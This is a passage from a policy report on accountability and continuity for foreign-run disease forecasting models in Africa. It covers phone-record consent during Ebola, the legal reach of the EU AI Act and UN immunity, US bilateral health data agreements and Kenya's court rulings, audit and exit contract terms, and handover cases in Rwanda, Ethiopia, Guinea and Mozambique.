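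Consent is hardest to settle when a model needs data about millions of people in an emergency. In the autumn of 2014, researchers and commentators urged phone companies and governments in West Africa to release call records for use against Ebola. In October, The Economist argued that researchers should have access to them. Phone companies store the time of every call or text and the mast that handled it. The sequence of masts shows roughly where a phone has been, and a modeller can add up these journeys to estimate how many people travel between districts. If a district with an outbreak sends 1,000 travellers a week to one town and 50 to another, the first town needs a treatment unit sooner.

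Flowminder, a Swedish non-profit, used such records from about 150,000 phones in Senegal, collected before the epidemic, to model movement in West Africa. Senegal was on the edge of the epidemic and had only one case. The model therefore relied on the assumption that people in Liberia and Sierra Leone travelled much as people in Senegal had, even after those two countries had closed borders and quarantined districts.

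Asking millions of subscribers for consent to use their phone records was impractical. Sierra Leone and Liberia had declared states of emergency, which might have allowed their governments to demand the records but would not automatically have allowed them to pass the records to foreign researchers. Neither country had a general data protection law or an authority to consult. Supporters of sharing the records could also argue that district totals were not personal data. In October 2014 the GSMA, the phone companies' trade association, issued privacy guidelines under which companies would keep the records on their own systems and release only the results of an analysis.

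Removing names would not have made the records anonymous. A 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users, led by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, found that knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of them. District totals are much safer, particularly if the company withholds any route with fewer than, say, 15 travellers. But withholding those routes would have hidden the quiet rural ones by which Ebola often reached new villages, so the safest data would have been the least useful there.

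The strongest objection was that nobody had shown the phone records would help. The lawyer Sean McDonald, in *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster* (2016), questioned whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefit, both for mapping movement and for tracing individual contacts. Erikson, the anthropologist who was living in Freetown at the time, concluded that phone data failed to help contain the epidemic. People in Sierra Leone share handsets and use several SIM cards, so a phone does not correspond to one person. Ebola also spreads through close contact with sick or dead people, and a phone mast covering several kilometres cannot detect that contact.

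The legal case was therefore much stronger for district totals than for individual records, and stronger for a short trial than for open-ended access. But even a lawful transfer would have left nobody answerable for the result. If treatment teams had gone to the wrong town because of a foreign group's map, a subscriber in Monrovia could at most have complained to the phone company, which had not made the map. Who is answerable still matters because several estimates of the 2026 epidemic's size, including BlueDot's, rely on travel data.

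### Rules where the operator sits

Ghana may not be able to rely on the EU AI Act if its own law can't reach the Berlin company. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system on the EU market or into use in the EU, to organisations in the EU that use one, and to foreign companies if the system's output is used in the EU. None of these conditions is met if the company sells its software only to Ghana's ministry, which runs it in Accra. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would also have covered European companies that supplied banned kinds of AI abroad, but the final law does not, and cholera forecasting isn't a banned use.

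The Act does apply if the company runs the model in Berlin and emails the forecasts, because it is then using an AI system in the EU. But the strict duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only to high-risk uses. The Act lists software that sorts emergency calls or triages emergency patients as high-risk, but not outbreak forecasts. The company would mainly have to make sure that its staff understand AI. The Act also exempts systems that serve only scientific research, an exemption many universities could claim for their models. It does not cover simple software that follows rules written by people, such as EIOS's keyword filters.

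Anyone, including a ministry in Accra, can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, but a disease forecast would give them few grounds to do so.

The EU's data protection law covers organisations established in the EU wherever the people in the data live, so a Ghanaian patient whose records the Berlin company leaked could complain to a German authority, which can impose fines. But the law gives no remedy for a wrong forecast.

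A UN body is even harder to sue. Under a 1947 convention, WHO and other specialised agencies are immune from lawsuits unless they waive their immunity, although they must provide some other way of settling private disputes. The UN itself has similar protection. Its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. The UN declined to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because the UN was immune. The UN secretary-general apologised in 2016 for not having done enough.

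Courts would probably also refuse to hear claims from people harmed by an EIOS alert or a UNICEF cholera forecast. A government can still press for changes to EIOS as a member of WHO, but it can hardly do so over one bad alert.

### The US health agreements

The most important new rules on health data in Africa are in aid agreements. By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed health agreements with the United States, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. The agreements replace programmes that the US Agency for International Development ran until the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) describes them as five-year plans under which US aid falls while the partner country's own health spending rises.

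The U.S. State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) gives two main reasons for the change. It says the old system encouraged charities to perpetuate themselves instead of handing work over to governments, and it aims to stop outbreaks before they reach the United States. Both goals require data. According to Munga and Mosero, partner governments have to meet agreed targets before they receive the next instalment of money, so health data are used to verify results.

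A funder that pays for HIV treatment can reasonably ask how many people receive it, but how much more the agreements cover is in dispute. Three months after signing the first, the United States had published few of the texts. The State Department posted five of them on 13 March 2026 and removed them days later, after The New York Times reported that the department had linked Zambia's health package to access to minerals (Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements*). The campaign group Public Citizen sued the department for the documents and collects those that have become public (*U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*).

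The most far-reaching terms cover specimens, meaning blood samples, viruses and their genetic sequences. Zimba (2026), in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*, reported that at least nine African countries agreed to send data and specimens within five days of a request. The United States can pass them to up to ten organisations outside its government, which the agreements do not name. The country that provided the specimens would have to pay for any resulting medicine, and would have access to it only after US domestic needs were met and if funds were available.

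Public Citizen compared seven signed specimen agreements with the US template. The versions signed by Nigeria, Mozambique and Uganda require the United States to tell those countries when it passes a sample on, but drop the template's limit of ten recipients. Nigeria and Uganda also obtained acknowledgement in publications. Under Nigeria's version, the United States "intends to share" relevant findings, which is weaker than a promise. At least 11 countries have signed such agreements, including Congo, where the BVD epidemic continues.

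The State Department describes the agreements as a model of "stronger accountability" (allAfrica's *Zambia* (2026)). They contain all three parts of accountability, but these apply mainly to the partner government. JURIST's *HRW*, a summary of Human Rights Watch's review of seven agreements, reports that the partner government must supply data, the United States judges whether it has done so, and an uncorrected failure can lead to a change in funding. If American modellers used the data for a forecast that turned out wrong, nobody would have a comparable duty to explain the error to the ministry.

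### The Kenyan court case

Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. The United States was to contribute $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya $850 million. A separate data-sharing agreement was to run for seven years, and the two governments would decide together which health data systems it covered, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7 year data sharing agreement*.

Both governments defended the data terms. Kenya's health minister, Aden Duale, said the shared data would be "de-identified and aggregated" and subject to Kenyan law (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025)). An American representative said Kenya would own the data, which would not identify individuals (allAfrica's *Kenya*). Kenya declined to sign a specimen agreement, and said it would share outbreak data on request if its regulators approved and the data concerned US-supported work (Devex's *Kenya limits US access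 to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*).

*Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026) reports that the agreement limits use of the data to agreed purposes, requires notice of breaches involving personal data, and makes Kenyan law prevail in a disagreement. The agreement also rules out sharing data on individuals "to the maximum extent practical", which leaves room for exceptions. The paper's main objection is that Kenya has no clear way to check what the United States does with the data, so compliance would depend largely on trust.

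Munga and Mosero read the agreement less favourably and find no binding limits on secondary use, such as training AI models. On Maleche and colleagues' reading, Kenya had a rule it couldn't enforce. On either reading, Kenya could not have found out whether a model had used its data. Kenya also had to tell the United States about outages and updates in its own systems, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *List of Conditions U.S. Must Meet in New Health Deal with Kenya*. A ministry needs the same kind of notice from the operators of foreign models.

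Kenyan activists and civil society groups went to court within days. They argued that the government had negotiated the agreement without public participation or proper parliamentary approval, and that it breached privacy rights and data protection law. The High Court suspended the data-sharing terms and then, on 19 December 2025, the whole framework.

The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension on 12 May 2026 and published its reasons in October. The government had said that a suspension threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans and that interrupted HIV and tuberculosis treatment could cause drug resistance. The judges agreed that some patients might die, "which is an irreversible consequence", and that the money might go elsewhere before the case ended (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026)). This was a strong argument for supplying the medicines but a weaker one for allowing the data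 transfers, which are also hard to reverse because Kenya can't verify that copies abroad no longer exist. The judges could have ruled on the medicines and the data separately only if the funding did not depend on the data.

On 8 December 2026 the High Court declared both agreements unconstitutional and void with immediate effect. Justice Patricia Nyaundi found that the government had not met the constitution's requirements for public participation, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). She refused the government's request for 30 days to hold diplomatic and legislative consultations. According to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), an announcement from KELIN, the health-rights group that Maleche heads, the court regarded the framework as a binding bilateral agreement but not a treaty, and held that it still required public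 participation.

If KELIN has described the grounds fully, the ruling concerns how the government made the agreements, and the government could sign the same data terms again after consulting the public. The ruling also binds only Kenya's government, so it would not require any American agency to delete any data Kenya sent after the suspension ended in May.

### Refusals and their price

Other governments objected before signing, or signed only part of what the United States offered.

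| Country | Main objection | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 25 years of health records, access without approval | Refused in April 2026 |
| Zimbabwe | Data and specimens without assured benefits | Refused in February 2026, and US health aid ended in September |
| Zambia | Patient data, specimens, a linked minerals deal | Signed on 8 October 2026 without the data and specimen clauses |
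| Namibia | Some of the data and specimen clauses, according to local media | US announced in September 2026 that it would phase out HIV funding |
| Tanzania | None stated | Signed a health agreement but no specimen agreement |

Ghana's objection bears most directly on disease models. Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads its Data Protection Commission, said the proposal covered metadata, dashboards, reporting tools and data models as well as health data, and gave ten US entities access without Ghana's prior approval. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) quotes him as calling this "outsourcing the health data architecture of the country to a foreign body". The article comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in showing US aid in a bad light. The Center for Global Development (2026), a research group in Washington, also reports that Ghana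 and Zimbabwe withdrew over data and specimens.

Zimbabwe's spokesman, Nick Mangwana, objected that the country would supply the raw material for discoveries with no assurance of access to the resulting products. He also said that the United States was offering no epidemiological data in return. An operator that received Zimbabwe's case counts could therefore have checked its forecasts against them, but the ministry would have had no data from abroad to run checks of its own.

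Zambia did better. It shelved its agreement in May after Washington asked it to sign a minerals pact at the same time. After a ten-month delay, it signed a deal worth $2.49 billion, including $1.52 billion from the United States (Zimba (2026), *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*). Health minister Roma Chilengi said the government had removed everything that raised concerns and would share no specimens. The senior US diplomat in Lusaka said that helping Zambia detect outbreaks quickly would also protect Americans. The United States was still seeking a separate minerals agreement (Cullinan (2026), *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement*).

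Zambia's deal shows that the United States did not consider the clauses essential in every case. Zambia's copper may have given it bargaining power that most countries lack. Zimbabwe rejected similar terms and lost all its US health aid. Namibia is losing support for its HIV programme, although neither government has publicly linked that decision to the data dispute.

### Contract terms that give a ministry leverage

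No law obliges a foreign operator to answer for a forecast, so a ministry has to create that obligation through a contract to which it is a party. If a donor pays the operator and the ministry merely receives the forecasts, as happened with BlueDot's work in Southeast Asia, only the donor can enforce the terms. A three-way contract lets the ministry enforce them while the donor pays.

Audit access should let the ministry, or an evaluator it chooses, see the log of dated outputs, the version history and the list of data sources, and run old inputs through the current software. A company may refuse to share its code, but these checks don't require it. The evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement to protect trade secrets, as long as the agreement does not cover the results.

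Incident notice means the operator must tell the ministry about faults before the ministry discovers them. The contract should list reportable faults, such as an outage of more than two days, a lost data source, a version change without warning, or an error that altered a forecast already sent. Under the IHR, the ministry has 24 hours to reply when WHO asks about a suspected outbreak. If an operator's alert prompted the request, that operator should have at most 24 hours to send the ministry its evidence.

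The operator should also publish the model's errors every year, including missed outbreaks, after the ministry has checked them against its own records. Neither side should be able to block publication. The ministry may find this uncomfortable because some errors will turn out to come from its own late or wrong counts. The two sides could delay publication by a few months during an active outbreak, but the contract should set the date.

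Withholding payment is the strongest way to enforce the contract because the ministry or donor can do it without going to court. If a dengue forecast costs $100,000 a year, the contract could let the donor hold back $30,000 until the data manager has scored the year's forecasts, and release it only if their average error was at least 10% smaller than the error from using last week's count as the forecast. The donor should hold the money because a ministry that could keep it would have a reason to find fault with the forecasts. Both sides should agree in advance on which version of the case counts to use for scoring.

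A badly chosen contract target can make a model worse. If it paid $5,000 for each outbreak detected, the operator could earn more by lowering the model's alert threshold. In the earlier example of 50 districts, moving from the middle threshold to the low one would earn the operator an extra $2,500 on average and give field teams about 100 more false alerts to check. The payment formula therefore has to count false alerts as well as missed outbreaks.

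The contract should also say who settles disputes. A judgment from a court in Accra may be difficult to enforce against a company in Toronto or Berlin, but more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958. Arbitration is too expensive for a $30,000 dispute, which is another reason to hold money back from the start. Ministries should check for clauses that supply the forecasts "as is" or limit the operator's liability to the fees paid. The contract should also set out what happens when it ends, including who keeps the software and the data.

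Many foreign models are free, so the ministry has no payment to withhold. But it does have dated, settled case data that the operator needs. It can share the data on condition that the operator keeps a log, gives notice of changes and publishes its errors, and stop sharing if the operator does not. Zimbabwe's experience suggests that this gives a ministry less influence over a large funder than over a university.

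Ministries would have more leverage if they asked for the same terms. Public Citizen recommends that African governments align the terms of their specimen agreements, since Nigeria, Mozambique and Uganda obtained rights that other countries did not. The same approach would suit contracts for models. An operator can easily refuse an audit clause that one small ministry proposes, but would find it harder to refuse one in a standard contract used by 20 ministries.

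## Who keeps the system running when the operator or the funder leaves

A contract can make an operator explain its errors only while the operator exists and somebody pays it. Error charts will not show that a model has stopped running, because it produces no new errors and its past scores do not change. A model could pass every accuracy test and shut down a month later. Users of Google Flu Trends lost the service in 2015.

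Partial withdrawals are harder to notice than complete ones. Mozambique's health ministry piloted a malaria forecasting model that used climate data, and nobody had yet evaluated its accuracy when developers from Oslo reviewed its code. They found that the climate feed had stopped working and that the model was forecasting from past malaria counts alone, according to DHIS2 (2025).

### Data, hosting, retraining and money

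To keep a model in use, a ministry needs rights to the data, a computer that runs the software, people who can refit the model and money for all of this. It may have one without the others. Mozambique's ministry owned the malaria data, but the country's public health institute built several of the models. Institute staff ran these by hand on request, and the malaria programme did not use the results routinely.

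The ministry's own pilot was hard to update because technicians had heavily modified the code to suit local computers and data formats. The original developer, a researcher at Lancaster University in Britain, later improved the model, but the technicians would have had to repeat their changes to adopt the new version.

What a ministry has left after a departure depends mainly on who ran the software and who could change it.

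| Arrangement | Example | Left after the operator goes | What may fail later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service run wholly abroad | Google Flu Trends | Saved outputs and any data already exported | Nothing, because the service has already ended |
| Software written abroad, hosted nationally | DHIS2 in Guinea | Data and working software | Updates, repairs and refitting |
| Model maintained by a national institute | The plan for malaria in Ethiopia | Data, software and people who can refit the model | Salaries paid by donors, inputs from abroad |

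National hosting prevents a sudden loss of forecasts, but the model may then decay slowly. A ministry will notice when a weekly forecast email does not arrive, but a model on the ministry's own server can keep producing forecasts for years after the last person who understood it has left.

### Babylon in Rwanda

Rwanda lost a digital health service in 2023 for reasons unrelated to its quality. Babyl, the Rwandan unit of the British company Babylon Health, had offered medical consultations by phone since 2016. Like a foreign-run disease model, it depended on a foreign operator. In March 2020 it signed a ten-year partnership with the government, according to allAfrica. By the end of 2022 it reported 2.8 million users, about a fifth of the population, and 4,000 consultations a day (Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*).

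The evidence on Babyl's quality of care was favourable. ICTworks, a website about technology in development, describes a study that used standardised patients, who are trained to present the same symptoms at every consultation. Babyl's staff prescribed 15 to 40% fewer unnecessary drugs and gathered more information in consultations that were 30% shorter.

Babylon, Babyl's parent company, lost $221.4 million in 2022. On 7 August 2023 a financing deal collapsed, and the next day Centene, an American insurer that provided almost half of Babylon's US business, ended nearly all its contracts with the company. Babylon filed for liquidation that month and Babyl closed, less than three and a half years into the ten-year agreement. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) reported on 21 August that the ministry was in a "race against time" to safeguard the service.

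Babylon had been struggling for months to find finance, so its accounts could have given a warning that Rwanda's consultation records could not. A ministry that relies on a private operator should therefore read the operator's financial reports as well as its accuracy reports. A fever surveillance model that used Babyl's consultations would have lost its input within weeks, and an operator abroad that missed the news might have mistaken the drop in consultations for a fall in illness.

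### Malaria forecasting in Ethiopia

The University of Oklahoma and Ethiopian partners built EPIDEMIA, a malaria forecasting system whose code is free, and piloted it in 47 districts of the Amhara region. Each week a user exports case counts from the national surveillance system, downloads satellite data on rainfall, temperature and vegetation, and runs a single script. In less than an hour, the script produces a report with forecasts up to 12 weeks ahead.

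Wimberly and Nekorchuk (2021) set out a four-year plan in *Malaria Early Warning in Ethiopia* to extend the system nationally and hand it over. When they tested it in Oromia, the country's largest region, its forecasts up to 12 weeks ahead were more accurate on average than two baselines that used only past case counts. They left out districts with 500 or fewer cases over six years because they could not fit the model reliably there.

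They warned against a "push button" handover, in which staff only learn to operate finished software. The environment in which malaria spreads keeps changing, so an Ethiopian team would have to modify the model as well as run it. Members would need graduate training in a field such as epidemiology or statistics, and the project would teach them programming, satellite data analysis and predictive modelling over several years.

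The data also need constant maintenance. Ethiopian districts often split, and their names and codes differ between datasets. The Oklahoma team did much of the matching by hand and wrote software to find zeros that meant missing reports. After a handover, somebody in Addis Ababa would have to redo the matching whenever boundaries changed. The satellite data come through Google Earth Engine, a free online service, so even a fully national team would depend on a foreign company. Ethiopia has its own weather stations, but health officials said they had limited access to the stations' data.

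The plan would cost about $2.6 million over four years, 51% of it for the American advisers. Pay for the three full-time staff in Ethiopia would total less than $200,000 a year. Two of them would be epidemiologists with overlapping duties, so that one resignation would not stop the forecasts. These amounts are small compared with the roughly $200 million Ethiopia spends on malaria each year. But the budget ends with the fourth year, and the team still had to find a donor. It had written the plan for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which has since closed.

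Foreign researchers had long known that the handover was unfinished. CMI's *Strengthening malaria and climate research in Ethiopia* describes a 2007–2012 Norwegian-Ethiopian project to develop a malaria prediction tool. *Integrating malaria surveillance with climate data for outbreak detection and forecasting* (Merkord, Liu and colleagues, 2017) lists the transfer of EPIDEMIA to Ethiopia's health sector as a continuing challenge. Neta, Pan and colleagues (2022), whose team includes Wimberly, concluded in *Advancing climate change health adaptation through implementation science* that formal work with the system's future owners should have started at the beginning. The Ethiopians they consulted strongly preferred to run and maintain the software themselves. EcoGRAPH's *Project Description* web page still describes the national plan as work in progress with USAID.

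Ethiopia's malaria cases rose from 4.1 million in 2023 to 7.3 million in 2024. In *Projecting Malaria Risk in Africa Accurately and Sustainably*, Githinji and Moturi attribute the surge to weather, conflict and resistance to insecticides and drugs, among other things. The national data the Oklahoma team prepared covered 2014 to 2019, when malaria was generally declining. A model fitted to those years would probably need refitting now, which requires a team with the right skills.

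Ethiopian staff produce simpler tools. According to PATH's *Program Update Report 2026 H1* (2026), an analyst in the national malaria programme publishes monthly bulletins and has written a handover guide so that future analysts can continue them. The Ethiopian Meteorological Institute's *11-20 October 2025 Assessment and 21-30 Forecast* (2025) reports that the climate favoured malaria mosquitoes in the western and southern half of the country. That information is too coarse to show which district needs drugs, but it would still be available if every foreign partner left.

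### DHIS2 in Guinea

Guinea chose to build up its case data first. Before the West African Ebola epidemic, health facilities sent their totals by phone and their case forms on paper. The ministry piloted DHIS2 for disease surveillance in two regions in 2017 and began weekly national reporting in January 2018. By February 2020, 98.5% of expected weekly reports were arriving, 72% of them on time (Reynolds, Martel and colleagues, 2022, *Implementation of DHIS2 for Disease Surveillance in Guinea*).

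Records of individual patients were much less reliable. From mid-2019 to March 2020, the system held individual reports for only a third of the measles cases in the weekly totals, and staff entered them an average of 23 days after the consultation. It also held 276 individual rabies reports, compared with nine cases in the weekly totals. Staff had used the rabies form for any animal bite, including snakebites, so a model trained on those forms would have learned to predict bites instead of rabies.

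The ministry controls access to the system, which runs on a server in Guinea with constant power and internet. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, a local team set up the new case module and dashboard without international help. This is good evidence that the country could keep the system running without its foreign partners' technical advice, at least for a while. But the paper says the automatic nightly backups were stored "in the server", which suggests that one fire or disk failure could have destroyed both the data and the copies.

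Guinea still depended on donors for the routine costs of surveillance, and nobody had calculated them. Reynolds and colleagues expected these costs to be fairly low and mainly for internet access, maintenance, supervision and refresher training. Many of the paper's authors worked for CDC, which funded the work, or for RTI International, the American organisation that supported it. *Lessons learned for surveillance system strengthening through capacity building and partnership engagement* (Hemingway-Foday, Diallo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the partners added sustainability plans in 2018, three years into the wider programme.

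In April 2019 the health minister ordered staff to stop using other reporting systems by 25 June, but districts were still sending the same weekly totals in Excel in January 2021. The double entry wasted time and may have made the DHIS2 data less complete. But the national health security agency had lost data in earlier systems, so its caution was understandable, and the spreadsheets gave it a backup.

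### US aid cuts and the 2026 epidemic in Congo

Eastern Congo lost surveillance capacity well before the United States cut its aid. The alert system that handled nearly 195,000 alerts around Beni closed within 12 weeks of the end of the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic. In *Could Emergency Diseases Surveillance Systems Be Transitioned to Routine Surveillance Systems?* (2022), Asghar, Abubakar and colleagues found no documented case of an emergency system becoming part of routine national surveillance. They say donors more often shrink a programme or leave than hand it to a local partner.

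The American cuts of 2025 were much larger. The table combines figures from *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* (del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro, 2026) and from Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who spoke to NPR (*This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began*, Michigan Public, 2026).

| Funding for Congo | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, all purposes | About $1.2 billion (2024) | About $715 million (2025) |
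| US health department | About $33 million (2024) | Under $10 million (2025) |
| Humanitarian aid, according to Konyndyk | Over $900 million (last year of the Biden administration) | $179 million (first year of the Trump administration) |

Konyndyk, who now heads Refugees International, argues that the cuts weakened detection. USAID had staff across the country who gathered information about disease, and CDC helped transport and analyse samples. Aid workers in conflict areas, where the government has little reach, also noticed and reported unusual illness. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, says that US funding for its outbreak preparedness work in eastern Congo ended in March 2025. CDC learned of the 2026 outbreak on 14 May, one day before the announcement. Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, said the agency used to be "the first or second call".

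The State Department told NPR it was "false" that the changes to USAID had harmed its ability to respond to Ebola. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues report that the department also disputes that the cuts caused the late detection. Satish Pillai of CDC said difficult conditions around the epicentre probably explained the delay, and did not answer a question about cuts at his own agency.

The funding figures are weak evidence about detection because most of the money paid for other things, such as food. The cuts and the epidemic were also further apart than the critics suggest. The steepest cuts came in the quarter that ended in September 2025, and the best estimates put the start of the epidemic about four months later, in late January or February 2026. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues write that these cuts ran directly into the months of undetected spread, but the two periods did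 not overlap. The cuts could still have mattered, because the lost staff and clinics would still have been missing when the epidemic began.

The same brief calls the comparison with Congo's 2012 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus "the closest thing to a controlled experiment". That outbreak ended with 59 cases, and CDC had a laboratory in the field within days of the first report. The brief does not give the date the first patient fell ill in 2012, so it cannot be used to compare the delays in 2012 and 2026. The 2026 epidemic also began in a different setting, a gold-mining area with armed conflict and a mobile population.

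Think Global Health (2026) suggests that unsuitable tests and the need to send samples to Kinshasa also caused delay. These problems explain much of the wait for confirmation after the alert of 5 May, but not the two months or more before it, unless earlier patients also tested negative on the same cartridge. The critics' argument is strongest for those earlier months, because aid workers and community reporting would have mattered most then. But long delays also happen without aid cuts, as in Guinea in 2014.

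The cuts probably made late detection more likely because they removed people who looked for illness and moved samples. The evidence does not show that these people would have found this outbreak sooner, and Konyndyk himself said it was difficult to be certain. Better evidence would come from comparing monthly alerts and samples from each health zone in Ituri, from 2024 to early 2026, with those from zones that lost less funding. The ministry should hold most of those records, and the American agencies should know which posts they stopped paying for.

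### National hosting and regional centres

The strongest practical argument for national hosting is that a ministry can replace a model without rebuilding the rest of the system. Chap, the forecasting platform for DHIS2, lets models from different research groups run through one standard interface on a country's own servers. Staff can test several models, including simple seasonal baselines, on the same past data and switch to another if a developer leaves (DHIS2). The climate and health project that includes Chap has grown from 10 pilot countries to 18, according to DHIS2.

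Chap can also make existing tools usable. In Laos, WHO and the University of Gothenburg had tested a dengue warning system that could not exchange data automatically with DHIS2, so the ministry never put it into routine use. The Oslo and Gothenburg teams have since built the connection. In Tanzania, a laboratory at the University of Dar es Salaam demonstrated Chap to the national malaria programme and others in January 2025 (UDSM DHIS2 Lab), so the country already has some of the expertise.

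Computers are a minor cost. The Ethiopian plan set aside $11,000 for them, about 6% of one year's pay for the local staff. Routine upkeep is harder. *DHIS2 Climate & Health Academy 2026 Wiki/AI*, an AI-assisted guide, warns that Chap cannot access newly imported climate data until somebody runs a separate step by hand. If staff forget this step, the new data will not reach the model, much as happened in Mozambique.

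Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, pays for Chap, which the Oslo team is still developing. If the funding ended, each country would keep its copy of the software but would have to find and fix faults on its own or with other users.

A locally run model may also be less accurate, but it can still be the better choice. De Hoop, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing National Government Systems to Integrate Malaria Early Warning Systems With Precision*, argue that very complex models may add little precision while becoming inaccessible to decision makers, and that oversimplified ones can misdirect resources. Suppose a foreign model's errors are 20% smaller than the baseline's and a local model's are 12% smaller. If the foreign model disappears after two years and the ministry falls back on the baseline, the average error reduction over five years is 8%, compared with 12% for a local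 model that runs throughout. The local model does better unless the foreign one lasts at least three years.

Small countries may not be able to hire and keep two or three modellers. Neta and colleagues report that developers of a malaria warning system gave part of the technology to universities in Peru and Ecuador instead of government agencies, partly because of rapid staff turnover in Peru. Barbados is putting a dengue forecast on its meteorological service's platform, with support from two Caribbean regional bodies. A group in Vietnam helps Laos with DHIS2.

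A regional centre with five modellers could serve six countries and cope with a resignation, whereas six national teams of two would need 12 people, and each team could still lose both members. But the centre would be another foreign operator, perhaps with the same donor as the service it replaced, and all six countries would ask for its help at once during a regional epidemic. It would be sensible for the centre to refit and test the models and for each ministry to run its own copy. Wimberly and Nekorchuk recommend a similar division within Ethiopia, with a national team doing the technical work and the regions interpreting the forecasts.

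### Minimum exit terms

A ministry should agree on how a service will end before the service starts. At a minimum, the contract should cover data, code, notice and a fallback.

The operator should send the ministry a complete copy of the system's data every month, in a format that ordinary software can open. It should contain the ministry's own data, the model's inputs where their licences allow, and every past output with its date. A copy promised for the end of the contract may never arrive, because a bankrupt operator may no longer control its servers.

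Escrow means that a neutral third party, such as a university or a specialist firm, holds the code and documentation and releases them under agreed conditions, for example if the operator closes, ends the service or sends no output for four weeks. The deposit should include the version that runs in the country with all its local changes, the fitted weights, a list of outside data sources and a licence for the ministry to use and modify everything. Once a year, someone who does not work for the operator should rebuild the model from the deposit and reproduce an old forecast. For a service that scans the news, the ministry also needs to know what the feeds would cost.

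Six months' notice would give a ministry time to move a model to another host, but not to train a team from nothing, for which the Ethiopian plan allowed three years. Both the operator and the funder should have to give this notice. An operator in liquidation can't keep the model running through the notice period, so the funder should set aside six months of running costs at the start, in an account the operator does not control.

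The fallback should be simple enough for one data manager to run on a laptop. For dengue or malaria, it could be last week's count or the seasonal average, both of which EPIDEMIA already calculates. For outbreak alerts, a named officer could phone every district office on Mondays. The ministry should keep the fallback running while the model still works, because staff will struggle to revive a spreadsheet that has gone unused for years.

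A ministry can test all of this with a yearly drill. Outside the main transmission season, it would stop using the service for two weeks without warning the provinces. One officer would still receive alerts for diseases such as Ebola. The ministry would record whether the fallback forecasts arrived and whether the escrow copy ran. It would also record how long it took anyone to notice the missing forecasts, to learn whether anyone was using them.
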